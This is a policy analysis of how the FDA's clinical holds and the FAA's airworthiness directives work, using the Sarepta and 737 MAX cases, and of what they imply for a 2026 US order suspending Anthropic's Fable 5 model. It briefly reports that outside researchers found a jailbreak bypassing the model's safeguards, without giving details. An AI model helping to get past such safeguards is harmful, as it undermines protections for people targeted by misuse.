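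The fourth reason gives the FDA much of its power, because officials can impose a hold when the sponsor hasn't supplied enough evidence to judge whether a drug is dangerous. They don't have to show that it is. Examples in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include impurities that the sponsor hasn't described well enough to assess, and animal studies that don't support the planned dose. Another of the agency's examples is a plan to dose every volunteer at the same time with a drug that might cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

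For Phase 2 and 3 trials, the FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Several companies opposed this in the 1980s, arguing that the agency should not stop a safe trial over its scientific quality. The agency replied in the preamble to its 1987 rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, that a trial that can't produce useful results needlessly exposes people to risk. It accepted that the word "clearly" put a substantial burden on officials. It also left the design of Phase 1 trials largely to sponsors to avoid obstructing new drugs at an early stage.

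The FDA has broader grounds for stopping trials that aren't designed to be "adequate and well-controlled", the standard for proving that a drug works. It can stop such a trial for drawing patients away from a better one, or because another drug has shown a better balance of benefit and risk. The head of the FDA can also stop one for not being "in the public interest", which is about as vague as the "necessary and appropriate" test in the EU's AI Act.

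### From the first call to the written explanation

Under an internal FDA procedure, only a division director or acting director may impose, keep or lift a hold, and they can't delegate that power to their staff. The director heads the division that reviews the application, so the person who decides supervises the scientists who have read the evidence.

Before ordering a hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can give the order by telephone, with only a brief explanation. The director must then send a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days.

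Companies asked for stronger protection when the FDA wrote these rules. One commenter pointed out that an "attempt to discuss" could mean anything from a casual phone call to a formal meeting. It wanted 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of other holds. Another wanted the FDA to delay holds unrelated to safety until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a hearing.

The FDA rejected both ideas. It argued that it needed a quick, informal procedure because it had only 30 days to review a new application and sponsors could significantly change a running trial without advance notice. It also extended its own deadline for the written explanation from the proposed 15 days to 30, because 15 might not be enough to write a complete one.

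The FDA's argument is convincing for the start of a hold but less so for the explanation that follows. Once the order is in force, no new patients are at risk, but the sponsor is losing time. It can spend a month knowing roughly what is wrong but not exactly what it has to fix. Goodwin warns that companies facing their first hold often don't realise this, and recommends finding out early whether the FDA's concern is about manufacturing or patients.

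### How a hold ends

To get a hold lifted, the sponsor must ask in writing and send a "complete response" that addresses every problem in the FDA's letter. The FDA then has 30 days to lift the hold or keep it, and must give its reasons in writing. Congress set this deadline by law in 1997, as the FDA explained when it changed its regulations to match. The agency had also promised to answer at least 75% of complete responses on time in fiscal 1998, and at least 90% in each of the next four years, according to FDA guidance from the period.

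If the FDA misses the deadline, however, the suspended trial still cannot resume until the agency allows it. This differs from a new trial, which can begin if the FDA does not respond in time.

Suppose the FDA imposes a hold by telephone on 1 March and sends its letter on 31 March. The sponsor needs until 10 May to run another animal study and write its response. The FDA then has 30 days, until 9 June, to answer, so the hold could last 100 days without anyone missing a deadline. If the response leaves out one of the problems listed in the letter, it isn't complete and the 30 days don't start.

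A hold has no maximum length. If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA can declare the application inactive and, after five more years, terminate it.

A sponsor that thinks the FDA is wrong can ask it to reconsider. Under section 312.48 of the regulations, procedural complaints, such as unanswered letters, go to an ombudsman if the division can't settle them. For scientific disagreements, the sponsor meets the officials responsible and can bring its own experts. It can also suggest that the FDA invite outside advisers, but the FDA decides whether to invite them.

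Besides these meetings, a sponsor can formally appeal to the supervisor of the official who made the decision, as FDA's *CDER Formal Dispute Resolution* describes. *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2020) calls this the agency's principal system of internal review. The person who hears the appeal therefore still works for the FDA. The agency tried a different formal appeals process in the 1980s but dropped it from the 1987 rules, partly because in more than a year sponsors had rarely used it successfully.

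Sponsors have stronger rights when the FDA wants to terminate an application. The agency normally has to propose the termination in writing, allow 30 days for a reply and offer a hearing if it rejects that reply. If there is an immediate and substantial danger to people's health, it can terminate first and offer the hearing afterwards. Clinical holds come with no right to a hearing, presumably because they are meant to be temporary. The lack of a hearing is harder to defend when a hold lasts a year, since a small company with one drug may run out of money before it ends.

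### How often holds happen and how long they last

Most new applications are not put on hold. The FDA's main drug centre receives about 1,500 a year, and in fiscal 2013 the vast majority went ahead within the 30 days. Of 956 cancer drug applications from 2014 to 2017, the agency put 75 (about 8%) on hold, according to an analysis relayed by the blog Awesome Capital (2024). Two thirds of those holds came before Phase 1 started, usually over safety, the planned doses or which patients could take part.

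Applications for some kinds of drug are stopped much more often. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* examined all 739 applications for plant-based drugs that the FDA had received by 2020. About a quarter were put on hold or withdrawn at the first review, often because the sponsor had supplied too little information.

The number of holds has grown. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained FDA records through a freedom of information request and counted 747 holds in 2022, compared with an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016, according to Awesome Capital. Holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose by 43%. Holds per application therefore rose by about 16%, so most of the growth came from companies proposing more trials.

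The trade publication Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* gave lower figures, with 380 holds at the main drug centre in fiscal 2022, the most in 12 years, and a 36% increase since 2014. The *Journal*'s total probably also includes the separate centre for biological products. Holds on gene and cell therapies, however, fell to 70 in 2022, less than half the number in 2018. The field doesn't seem to have been shrinking, since the office that reviewed these therapies had 666 applications in 2020, up from fewer than 400 in 2014, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*.

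Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for holds on initial applications from fiscal 2013, followed by concerns about the trial itself and then the results of animal tests. Hold rates were similar for companies and academic researchers, and for drugs for rare and common diseases. More than half the held applications became active within a year. Many holds were probably avoidable, because the FDA had already published guidance on the points that sponsors got wrong.

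The holds that the public hears about have a different mix of causes. Of 39 cancer-trial holds that became public between 2016 and 2021, 29 were about toxic effects and only 7 about manufacturing. The toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve. Cancer drugs may have different problems from other drugs, and some of these trials were further along. But companies also seem likely to announce a hold more often when a patient has been harmed than when a chemical analysis is missing. If so, press coverage gives a misleading picture of why the FDA stops trials.

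These figures don't show whether the FDA imposes too many holds, because they don't count the patients whom the stopped trials would have harmed or those who went without a useful drug because it arrived late. To reduce delay earlier in the process, the agency began a pilot in September 2026 in which outside research institutions help sponsors prepare applications for first trials in humans (FDA, 2026). Sponsors can submit these applications in parts, according to RAPS's *FDA to test new approach to expediting Phase 1 trials*. If the outside experts catch the gaps that now lead to holds, the pilot could save time without lowering the standard.

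### Who learns of a hold

The FDA doesn't announce most holds. Under a Code of Federal Regulations rule, *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014), it won't confirm that an application exists unless somebody has already made that public. The public therefore learns about individual holds mainly from sponsors, as *Pink Sheet* notes. One example is bluebird bio, whose gene therapy for sickle cell disease was on hold for a year.

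A publicly traded company usually tells its investors about a hold on an important drug, because concealing it could lead to a lawsuit for misleading them. Private companies and universities have no public shareholders to inform. Patients in the trial normally find out when their treatment stops, and sponsors must promptly tell the investigators about significant new risks. People thinking of joining a trial can check ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that may list it as suspended. But sponsors generally don't have to register Phase 1 trials, where many holds occur.

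Defenders of this secrecy usually argue that an application contains trade secrets and would show competitors what a company is working on. That is a good reason to keep a formula or a manufacturing process confidential, but a weaker one for hiding the fact that the FDA has stopped a trial, at least once the company has publicly announced the drug.

Companies have a poor record of explaining a closely related kind of bad news, the FDA's refusal to approve a drug for sale. The agency gives its reasons in a "complete response letter" (not to be confused with a sponsor's complete response to a hold). In a 2015 internal analysis, it found that sponsors left out 85% of its safety and efficacy concerns when they announced these refusals, according to FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Companies are much more open about good news. FDA researchers found that companies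 had disclosed 222 of 249 applications to sell a new drug, usually within a week, according to CSPI's *The filing of new drug applications, generally kept secret by FDA*. Neither study covered holds, but a company has the same motive to play down a hold as a refusal.

The FDA began publishing its refusal letters itself, but paused their real-time release in April 2026 after a challenge by the law firm Covington & Burling, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In June the lawyer Eva Temkin argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs broke the agency's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The FDA still made the letters a priority in the transparency plan it released in October. The plan also covers drug labels and inspection records but apparently not clinical holds, according to the summary in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure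 Priorities Across Drug Development* (Studna, 2026). By 12 November the agency seemed to have stopped publishing the letters, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). An agency that wants to publish its reasons for a halt evidently needs clear legal authority first.

### Drugs already on sale

A clinical hold can't take an approved drug out of pharmacies. If a marketed drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA normally asks the company to recall it or stop selling it, and most companies agree. The agency has no general power to order a recall of ordinary drugs, but it can warn the public or go to court to have the product seized.

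The government can also suspend a drug's approval, but the test is much stricter than for a hold. The health secretary has to find an "imminent hazard to the public health", can't delegate that decision, and must offer the company an expedited hearing afterwards. The best-known case is the 1977 suspension of the diabetes drug phenformin.

Biological products, such as vaccines and gene therapies, come under a different law. The FDA can order a recall of a batch or other quantity that presents an imminent or substantial hazard. It can also suspend a product's licence if there is a danger to health and the agency has reasonable grounds to revoke the licence.

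The government therefore needs less evidence to stop a trial than to stop sales of an approved drug. This is partly because patients may already depend on the approved drug, and partly because its maker has already shown the FDA evidence that it works. Fable 5 had paying customers who may have depended on it when the order came, so in that respect it was closer to an approved drug.

### Sarepta and Elevidys

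Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Patients receive a single infusion of a modified virus that carries a shortened version of a missing gene into their cells. The FDA first approved it in June 2023 for children aged four and five, and a year later it extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

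In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a teenager had died of acute liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and in June it reported a second such death. Neither patient could walk, and Sarepta stopped shipping the drug for such patients while it looked for a way to reduce the risk. In July it became public that a 51-year-old man in an early trial of a different Sarepta therapy had also died of liver failure. He had another form of muscular dystrophy, but his treatment used the same type of virus.

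On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that other disease on clinical hold. The same day, its leaders met the company and asked it to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta had to comply with the hold, but it refused the request. It said its analysis showed no new or changed safety signal in patients who could walk, and that it would continue to supply them. The FDA announced its request and the refusal that evening. Sarepta's shares fell by more than a third that day.

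Three days later Sarepta gave in and agreed to pause all shipments from the end of 22 July. It said that the pause would give it time to answer the FDA's questions and finish a new safety warning, and that it wanted to keep a productive relationship with the agency.

The FDA then investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. On 28 July it announced that the death appeared to be unrelated to the treatment, and recommended that Sarepta resume shipments to patients who could walk. The full pause had lasted six days. In November the FDA withdrew approval for patients who couldn't walk and approved a new label with the agency's most prominent type of warning, about liver injury and liver failure.

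The FDA's request was not binding, but Sarepta could not easily ignore it. The agency could have tried to suspend the licence, and it would also decide the wording of the label and the future of the company's other therapies. The request was probably backed by a threat, even if nobody stated it, which would place it between a voluntary decision and a binding order.

Both sides could claim some support from the outcome. Patients who could walk kept their access to Elevidys, as Sarepta had argued they should on 18 July. The FDA got a stronger warning and a permanent limit on who could receive the drug. It had acted because of three deaths that might have had a common cause, and the infusion can't be reversed, so a pause of a few days was easy to justify.

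The way the pause ended is harder to defend, because the FDA hadn't published any conditions for lifting it when it made the request. Without an order, Sarepta had no complete response to file and no 30-day deadline to rely on. Families waiting for treatment couldn't have known whether the pause would last a week or a year. They did at least know that the FDA had asked for it and why, because the agency announced the request the day it made it.

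## How an airworthiness directive restricts or grounds an aircraft

Aviation regulators usually handle a dangerous product already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires owners to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft or part. Most directives let aircraft keep flying while airlines do the required work, such as inspecting a part for cracks or replacing it, but a directive can also forbid all flights until the work is done. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes its directives in full, except for a few that involve security, so anyone can read what the danger is and what owners must do about it.

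### The two findings behind a directive

Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the FAA issues a directive when it finds that an aircraft, engine, propeller or piece of equipment has an unsafe condition and that others built to the same type design probably have it or will develop it. A type design is the approved design from which a manufacturer builds every copy of a model.

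Suppose a mechanic fits a bolt badly and it falls out in flight. That aircraft was unsafe, but the FAA can't issue a directive unless other aircraft probably have the same fault. If the bolt instead fell out because the design lets it work loose, every aircraft of that model is suspect.

The rules don't define "unsafe" or set a threshold for how likely an accident must be. The FAA instead has to justify each finding in public. A draft revision of the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives Manual* tells staff to explain what the danger is, how it was discovered and what could happen if the agency did nothing.

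Whoever operates the aircraft must comply with the directive, and each flight without the required work is a separate violation. An airline may therefore have to stop using an aircraft because of the manufacturer's mistake.

### The normal route

An FAA engineer first sets out the facts in a worksheet, which several managers sign. The agency then publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal of rules, and normally gives the public at least 30 days to comment. After considering the comments, the agency can publish a final rule, but that rule can't add a burden that readers of the proposal had no reason to expect. In the manual's example, a proposal about the tail wheel can't become a rule that also covers the main landing gear.

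Companies use the chance to comment. Boeing, Delta, FedEx and United responded to a proposal about cracks in the Boeing 767, according to the FAA's 2026 final rule. Boeing asked for a more exact description of where the crack that prompted the proposal had appeared. The FAA published its answer to each comment.

FAA staff often need the manufacturer's data to write a directive, so the manual lets them talk to the company. Once managers have approved the worksheet, staff must put the substance of these conversations on the public record. For important conversations, the record covers who took part, what they said on each topic and anything the officials promised. Staff can't show outsiders a draft, because that could look like a request for their approval. A record like this would have settled much of the dispute over what officials asked Anthropic to do on 12 June.

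### The emergency route

The FAA can skip the proposal if it has "good cause", which for directives usually means that waiting for comments would put people at risk. The manual tells staff that their own slowness or a heavy workload isn't good cause.

If the FAA can wait a few days for publication, it issues a final rule in the *Federal Register* and asks for comments afterwards. If it can't wait, it issues an emergency directive and must send it to the affected owners and operators within 24 hours of signature. An emergency directive binds only people who receive it. The FAA must publish essentially the same text within 30 days, which makes it binding on everyone else and opens it to comment. Only a director or deputy director can sign a directive, and one that grounds aircraft also needs clearance from more senior officials.

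An emergency directive can normally require only measures that are themselves urgent. Suppose airlines need to check a bracket for cracks within ten days and could fit a stronger one over the next two years. The FAA can order the checks at once, but it must propose the new bracket separately and take comments on it. The manual calls breaking this rule "bootstrapping". Without the rule, officials could use an emergency to impose permanent requirements without first taking comments.

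### Other ways to comply, and permission to move an aircraft

Anyone can propose an "alternative method of compliance" or a different deadline, if the result is acceptably safe. An airline might do this because it knows a better way to remove the danger, or because it has modified its aircraft so that the required inspection no longer works. The proposal usually goes through the airline's FAA inspector to a manager at the office named in the directive. The airline can use the alternative only if that manager approves it, and the rules set no deadline for the decision. Other owners can ask the office which alternatives it has already approved.

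A special flight permit lets an owner fly a grounded aircraft to a place that can repair it. The FAA can add conditions or refuse. After a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 in 2024, the FAA allowed permits only for unpressurized flights, which presumably removed most of the force that could push a panel out. After an engine tore off an MD-11 in 2025, which can happen as easily to an empty aircraft as to a full one, the FAA ruled out permits unless a manager specifically approved one.

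### How a directive ends

For an airline, a grounding ends separately for each aircraft, once that aircraft gets the required work. The directive has no expiry date. Under the manual, staff are not to remove a directive merely because every owner has complied, since the unsafe design is still approved and someone could undo the repair.

The FAA widens a directive or changes its requirements by replacing it with a new one. To remove a directive, the agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments, just as it does to create one. The FAA calls many emergency directives "interim actions" to warn owners that a longer-term requirement may follow.

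### The emergency order that grounded the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. According to Business Jet Traveler, it warned that wrong readings from a sensor could lead the aircraft's software to force it into a dive. The directive required airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual but left the software unchanged, so it depended on pilots to cope with the danger. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

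Three days later the FAA grounded the MAX with an emergency order of prohibition rather than a directive. The order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (FAA, 2019), shows how the two differ.

| | Airworthiness directive | Emergency order of March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the FAA find? | An unsafe condition that other products of the same design probably share | An emergency in air safety that requires immediate action |
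| Who must obey? | Operators of US-registered aircraft | US airlines everywhere, and anyone flying a MAX in US territory |
| Does it say how to fly again? | Yes, through inspections, repairs or limits on use | No |
| When does it end? | For each aircraft, when the work is done | When the head of the FAA decides that the emergency no longer requires it |

The acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, based the order on new information from the wreckage and on satellite tracking, which together showed "some similarities" between the crashes that justified investigating whether they had a shared cause. That evidence would have only weakly supported a finding that the design was unsafe, which is probably why he didn't use a directive. The order let aircraft already in the air land and allowed permits for flights without passengers, such as those to a storage site. It also included instructions for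 anyone with a substantial interest to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

### Why other countries acted first

Miller and Gillies (2019) reported for the Associated Press that Canada and some 40 other countries had already barred the MAX, while the FAA maintained that it had no data showing the jets were unsafe. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), Elwell had said only the day before that he had no basis for grounding them.

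The FAA wanted evidence of a fault before it would ground the aircraft, an approach that keeps aircraft flying when little is known. Many other regulators grounded it while investigators looked for a fault, because they considered two crashes of a new model in under five months reason enough.

The FAA's approach is reasonable for most accidents, since many have nothing to do with the aircraft's design and grounding a fleet strands many people. It was harder to defend in the MAX's case because the agency had known since November how a bad sensor could push the plane into a dive. The FAA had also certified the MAX, so grounding it meant casting doubt on the agency's own work. Foreign authorities may have found the decision easier.

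The FAA also faced pressure that day from President Trump, who called for the grounding, and from Boeing, which Business Jet Traveler reports recommended one while insisting that it had full confidence in the aircraft. It is therefore hard to tell how much the satellite and wreckage data changed the agency's mind.

### What the MAX needed in order to return

The grounding lasted 20 months. On 18 November 2020, FAA head Steve Dickson signed an order that let the MAX return to service after required changes. The agency also issued a directive, which it had proposed for comment in August. Each aircraft needed new flight-control software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one, new display software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a test flight without passengers. Airlines also had to revise the flight manual, and pilots needed new training, including simulator time.

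The FAA's order grounding the MAX specified no work that airlines could do to return the aircraft to service, so they had to wait until the FAA issued a directive specifying the work each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

### The 737-9 door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX lost a door plug over Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening for an exit the airline doesn't need. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day and put the number of grounded aircraft at 171. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024), the published rule, lists 144 on the US register.

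The directive banned further flight until each aircraft had passed an inspection "using a method approved by" a named FAA manager. No approved method existed when it came out. Airlines knew what kind of work they had to do and who would judge it, but not yet the details. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) and its press releases show how the details emerged:

- On 8 January the FAA approved a first method. Its approval letter, the FAA's *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51*, refers to a letter that Boeing had sent the same day.
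- On 9 January the agency announced that Boeing was revising its instructions after feedback.
- On 12 January the FAA (2024) demanded more data from Boeing before it would approve a final version.
- By 17 January the first 40 inspections were complete, and the agency began to review the results.
- On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved the final procedure, after a board of safety experts had examined it.

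Mechanics had to inspect certain bolts, guide tracks and fittings, look closely at both door plugs and dozens of related parts, retighten fasteners and repair any damage. An aircraft that passed could fly again. The FAA took 18 days to settle on the procedure.

In the published directive, the FAA estimated that an inspection would take up to eight hours of labour and cost up to $680 per aircraft. Under the agency's manual, staff count only labour and parts, so the estimate left out almost three weeks of lost flights, which surely cost the airlines far more.

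The plug's design was sound, and the inspections were meant to confirm that each aircraft matched it. A directive to airlines can't fix problems at the factory, so the FAA also refused to let Boeing expand production of the MAX. A six-week audit found several apparent quality-control failures at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems.

### The MD-11 and the Airbus A320

On 4 November 2025 the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo plane tore off during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, along with the pylon that joined it to the wing. Fifteen people died. The FAA grounded all MD-11s by emergency directive on 8 November. Six days later it replaced that directive with one that also covered the older DC-10 and MD-10, because their pylons were similar. The new directive, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), applied to 167 US-registered aircraft.

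Investigators still didn't know why the engine had come off, but the FAA could make both findings because losing an engine and pylon is plainly unsafe and the other aircraft had the same kind of structure. In March 2019, the FAA had seen two crashes but couldn't yet identify the part or system that had failed.

The grounding lasted six months. In May 2026 the FAA approved a Boeing procedure that required airlines to replace a bearing in the pylon, according to Kulisch, in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. FedEx, which had 29 MD-11s, resumed flights on 10 May, but UPS had retired its fleet. In April, Kentucky congressman Morgan McGarvey had urged the FAA to issue an emergency directive grounding the model permanently (McGarvey, 2026). FedEx plans to retire its MD-11s by 2032 and, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026), has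 begun buying replacements.

The Airbus case ended much faster. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down without any command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a particular software version. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive, and the FAA issued its own. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but by 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 still needed the work. Airlines could move this quickly because most of the aircraft needed only a return to an earlier, unaffected version of the software, which took a few hours, though others needed new hardware.

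### Where the evidence comes from

The FAA learns of most defects from the companies that build and fly aircraft. Manufacturers must report certain failures, such as fires and significant structural defects, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. Airlines file "service difficulty reports" on faults they find, and the FAA collects these reports in a database. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, supplies findings but can't ground an aircraft.

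An international agreement also obliges governments to exchange safety information about aircraft in service. The authority in the country responsible for a design normally takes the lead, which is why Europe led on the A320. Under the FAA's manual, staff who suspect a fault in a foreign design should share the data early with that country's authority. The agency also notifies other authorities about major safety actions. On 20 March 2019, for example, the FAA (2019) sent them an update explaining why it had grounded the MAX.

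The MD-11 shows how this reporting can still fail. Boeing received its first report of a broken pylon bearing 23 years before the crash, according to Aviation Week. An NTSB hearing in May 2026 linked the part to at least ten earlier incidents, of which companies had formally reported only four to regulators (The STAT Trade Times, 2026). A duty to report also helps only if someone can see that several reports describe the same problem, and witnesses described inconsistent part names and codes in the FAA's database that make it harder to search for trends, according to AVweb's *NTSB*.

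### Reliance on the manufacturer

The main criticism of the system is that the FAA depends on analysis by manufacturers, which have commercial reasons to consider a defect minor. In 2011 Boeing wrote to airlines about four failures of the MD-11 bearing on three aircraft. It had concluded that such a failure wouldn't endanger a flight, according to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*. Boeing recommended a redesigned bearing to airlines that needed a replacement, but didn't forbid them to fit the old design.

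Former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that McDonnell Douglas, which Boeing later took over, had called failures of this part a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. Boeing, however, formally reviewed only two of the earlier MD-11 reports and found no danger to flight in either.

UPS shares some of the blame. It never required the detailed inspections that could have revealed the fault, according to the Associated Press' *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (2026). UPS engineers replied at the hearing that Boeing's documents hadn't presented the failures as a flight risk, Air Data News reported. That supports the critics, because an airline that trusted Boeing's assessment had less reason to require detailed inspections.

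The FAA relies on Boeing during a grounding too. Boeing wrote the inspection instructions for both the 737-9 and the MD-11. The FAA has also delegated some of its authority to a unit inside Boeing, and both directives let that unit approve certain alternative repairs.

Defenders of the system can reply that the company responsible for an aircraft's design knows it best. It holds the drawings and test data and hears from airlines worldwide. If the FAA had to repeat all that analysis, groundings would probably last longer without improving safety. The agency can reject what it receives, as it did in January 2024 when it reopened a method it had approved days earlier and demanded results from 40 aircraft. Its manual forbids staff to drop a directive just because a manufacturer assures them that every aircraft already complies.

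This answer works well after a grounding begins, when officials know what to ask and the manufacturer wants its aircraft back in the air. It works much less well in the years before an accident, when a company that considers a defect harmless may never report it to the FAA. The agency could require reports of every failure of a critical part, whatever the manufacturer thinks of the risk, but it would then have many more reports to search in a database where it already struggles to spot trends.

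## How far AI models resemble drugs and aircraft

The FDA and the FAA have been halting dangerous products for decades, so their procedures are an obvious starting point for halting AI models. The argument for borrowing them has four premises:

1. The company that makes a product holds most of the evidence about its dangers.
2. A mistake can hurt people who never agreed to take the risk.
3. An authority with the right expertise can stop the product's use quickly.
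4. Fair procedure makes halts better and easier for companies to accept.

If all four are also true of AI, a government that halts a model should follow rules like those for drugs or aircraft, even if models don't resemble either product in any other way.

### The four premises applied to AI models

Developers hold evidence that outsiders can't see, especially about how customers use a model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. But outsiders can test a model far more easily than a drug or an aircraft, because anyone with an account can prompt it. Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the June order, and for a while the government knew more about the case against Fable 5 than Anthropic did. On the evening of the order, Anthropic had reviewed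 a report that it believed was "the basis" of the order, but it was guessing which evidence it had to answer. A fair procedure for AI would therefore have to make the government share evidence too.

The risk to outsiders is, if anything, a stronger reason to halt an AI model than to halt a drug trial or ground an aircraft. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, but the victim of a cyberattack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. But halting a model can also endanger outsiders, whereas grounding one type of aircraft doesn't make the others less safe. Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and Axios reported that the withdrawal in June weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

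The US government showed in June that it can stop a model within hours, but it is less clear whether the right experts make the decision. At the FDA, the director who imposes a hold supervises the scientists who have read the evidence, whereas BIS relies on a separate body, CAISI, for technical assessments. The EU's AI Office does better at combining technical assessment with decision-making, but it has few staff.

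The claim that fair procedure makes companies accept a halt is the hardest to support. When the FAA grounded the 737-9 in January 2024, Boeing announced that "we agree with and fully support" the decision, according to Flightradar24's *The 737-9 MAX grounding*. Anthropic obeyed the order it received but called it a misunderstanding. The FAA's procedure may explain some of this difference, but Boeing could hardly have objected. A panel had just blown out of one of its aircraft in flight, and within days United's mechanics found bolts on other aircraft that needed tightening.

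A better argument for procedure is that it improves the decision itself, because engineers can test written reasons. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could match what the report showed. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether this answered the government's concern, because the government hadn't explained the concern in detail.

### The regimes side by side

The EU column covers both the ordinary power to request a withdrawal and the urgent interim measures that the Commission added in July 2026.

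| | Clinical hold | Emergency airworthiness directive | June 2026 order | GPT-5.6 request | EU power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unreasonable risk, missing information or another listed ground | An unsafe condition that needs immediate action | A reported jailbreak and fear of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Security concerns about a very capable new model | A measure is "necessary and appropriate", or there is an urgent risk of serious damage |
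| Standard of evidence | A finding that a listed ground applies | A finding that other products of the same design probably share the condition | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion | None made public | None stated for a withdrawal; an apparent breach for an interim measure |
| Written reasons | Full explanation within 30 days | In the directive | Legal grounds, but no details of the concern | None made public | Exact grounds, in the decision |
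| Time limits | 30 days to explain, 30 days to answer a complete response | Normally 30 days to publish | None | None | At least 10 working days for the provider to respond, unless urgent |
| Partial measures | Some studies or patients can continue | Inspections, limits on use, special flight permits | None at first; listed organisations regained Mythos 5 on day 14 | About 20 customers got access | Risk reduction or restricted availability |
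| Lifting conditions | Fix the listed problems or otherwise satisfy the FDA | Complete the required work on each aircraft | None beyond applying for a licence | None made public | None set by law |
| Publication | Normally none by the FDA | *Federal Register* | None by Commerce; reporters saw the letter | News reports, then OpenAI's announcement | Articles 93 and 94 require none |

The AI cases are weakest on the conditions for lifting restrictions. US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The FDA's test is nearly as loose. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lets a trial resume when the sponsor corrects the problems or "otherwise satisfies the agency". But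 the FDA has to explain the problems to the sponsor in a letter, while Anthropic had to find out what the government's concerns were in meetings.

### The June order under the older rules

This hypothetical applies the drug and aircraft regimes to the June order, counting 12 June as day 0. It favours the government in one respect, because it applies the test for a clinical hold to both models. That test suits Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but Fable 5 was already on general sale, and the test for suspending a drug on sale is much stricter.

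By day 1, the FDA would have tried to settle the problem with Anthropic, unless people faced an immediate and serious risk. The three calls on 12 June probably count as an attempt. Even a hold order given by telephone would then have named the models and briefly explained why they were on hold. Lutnick's letter named the models and cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but didn't explain what had created that risk.

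The FAA would have had to put much more in writing by day 1. Its first directive on the MD-11 described the accident and the danger, banned flights until each aircraft passed an inspection, and gave the telephone number of the manager who would approve the inspection method. The FAA issued it while the cause of the accident was "currently under investigation". While still investigating, Commerce could likewise have described the reported bypass and named someone to judge a fix.

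By day 7, neither agency would have had to give Anthropic anything further in writing. The FDA's full explanation wouldn't have been due until 12 July, and the FAA normally has the same 30 days to publish an emergency directive. In practice the FAA has moved faster. It published the MD-11 directive on day 6, invited comments and promised to post a summary of each substantive conversation about it. On day 6 of the 737-9 grounding, it announced in *For the Safety of American Travelers* (2024) that it needed more data before approving Boeing's instructions. On day 6 of the June order, four members of Congress were still asking Lutnick what criteria he would use to rescind it and who in the administration would decide. In the letter from the Office of Representative Liccardo, they asked for answers by 26 June.

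On day 6, the FAA also widened the MD-11 grounding to older aircraft models with similar pylons. If Commerce had taken the same approach, it would have checked whether other AI models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers, and found that several could. It would then have had to restrict those models too, accept that the behaviour wasn't dangerous, or explain what made Fable 5 different.

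The order on Fable 5 ended on day 18. The FDA would still have had 12 days to explain such a decision in writing. If it had taken all 12 and Anthropic had sent a complete response the same day, the agency's answer could have come as late as 11 August. The FAA approved the final inspection procedure for the 737-9 on day 18 of that plane's grounding, but the MD-11 grounding lasted six months. Drug or aircraft rules therefore probably wouldn't have brought Fable 5 back any sooner.

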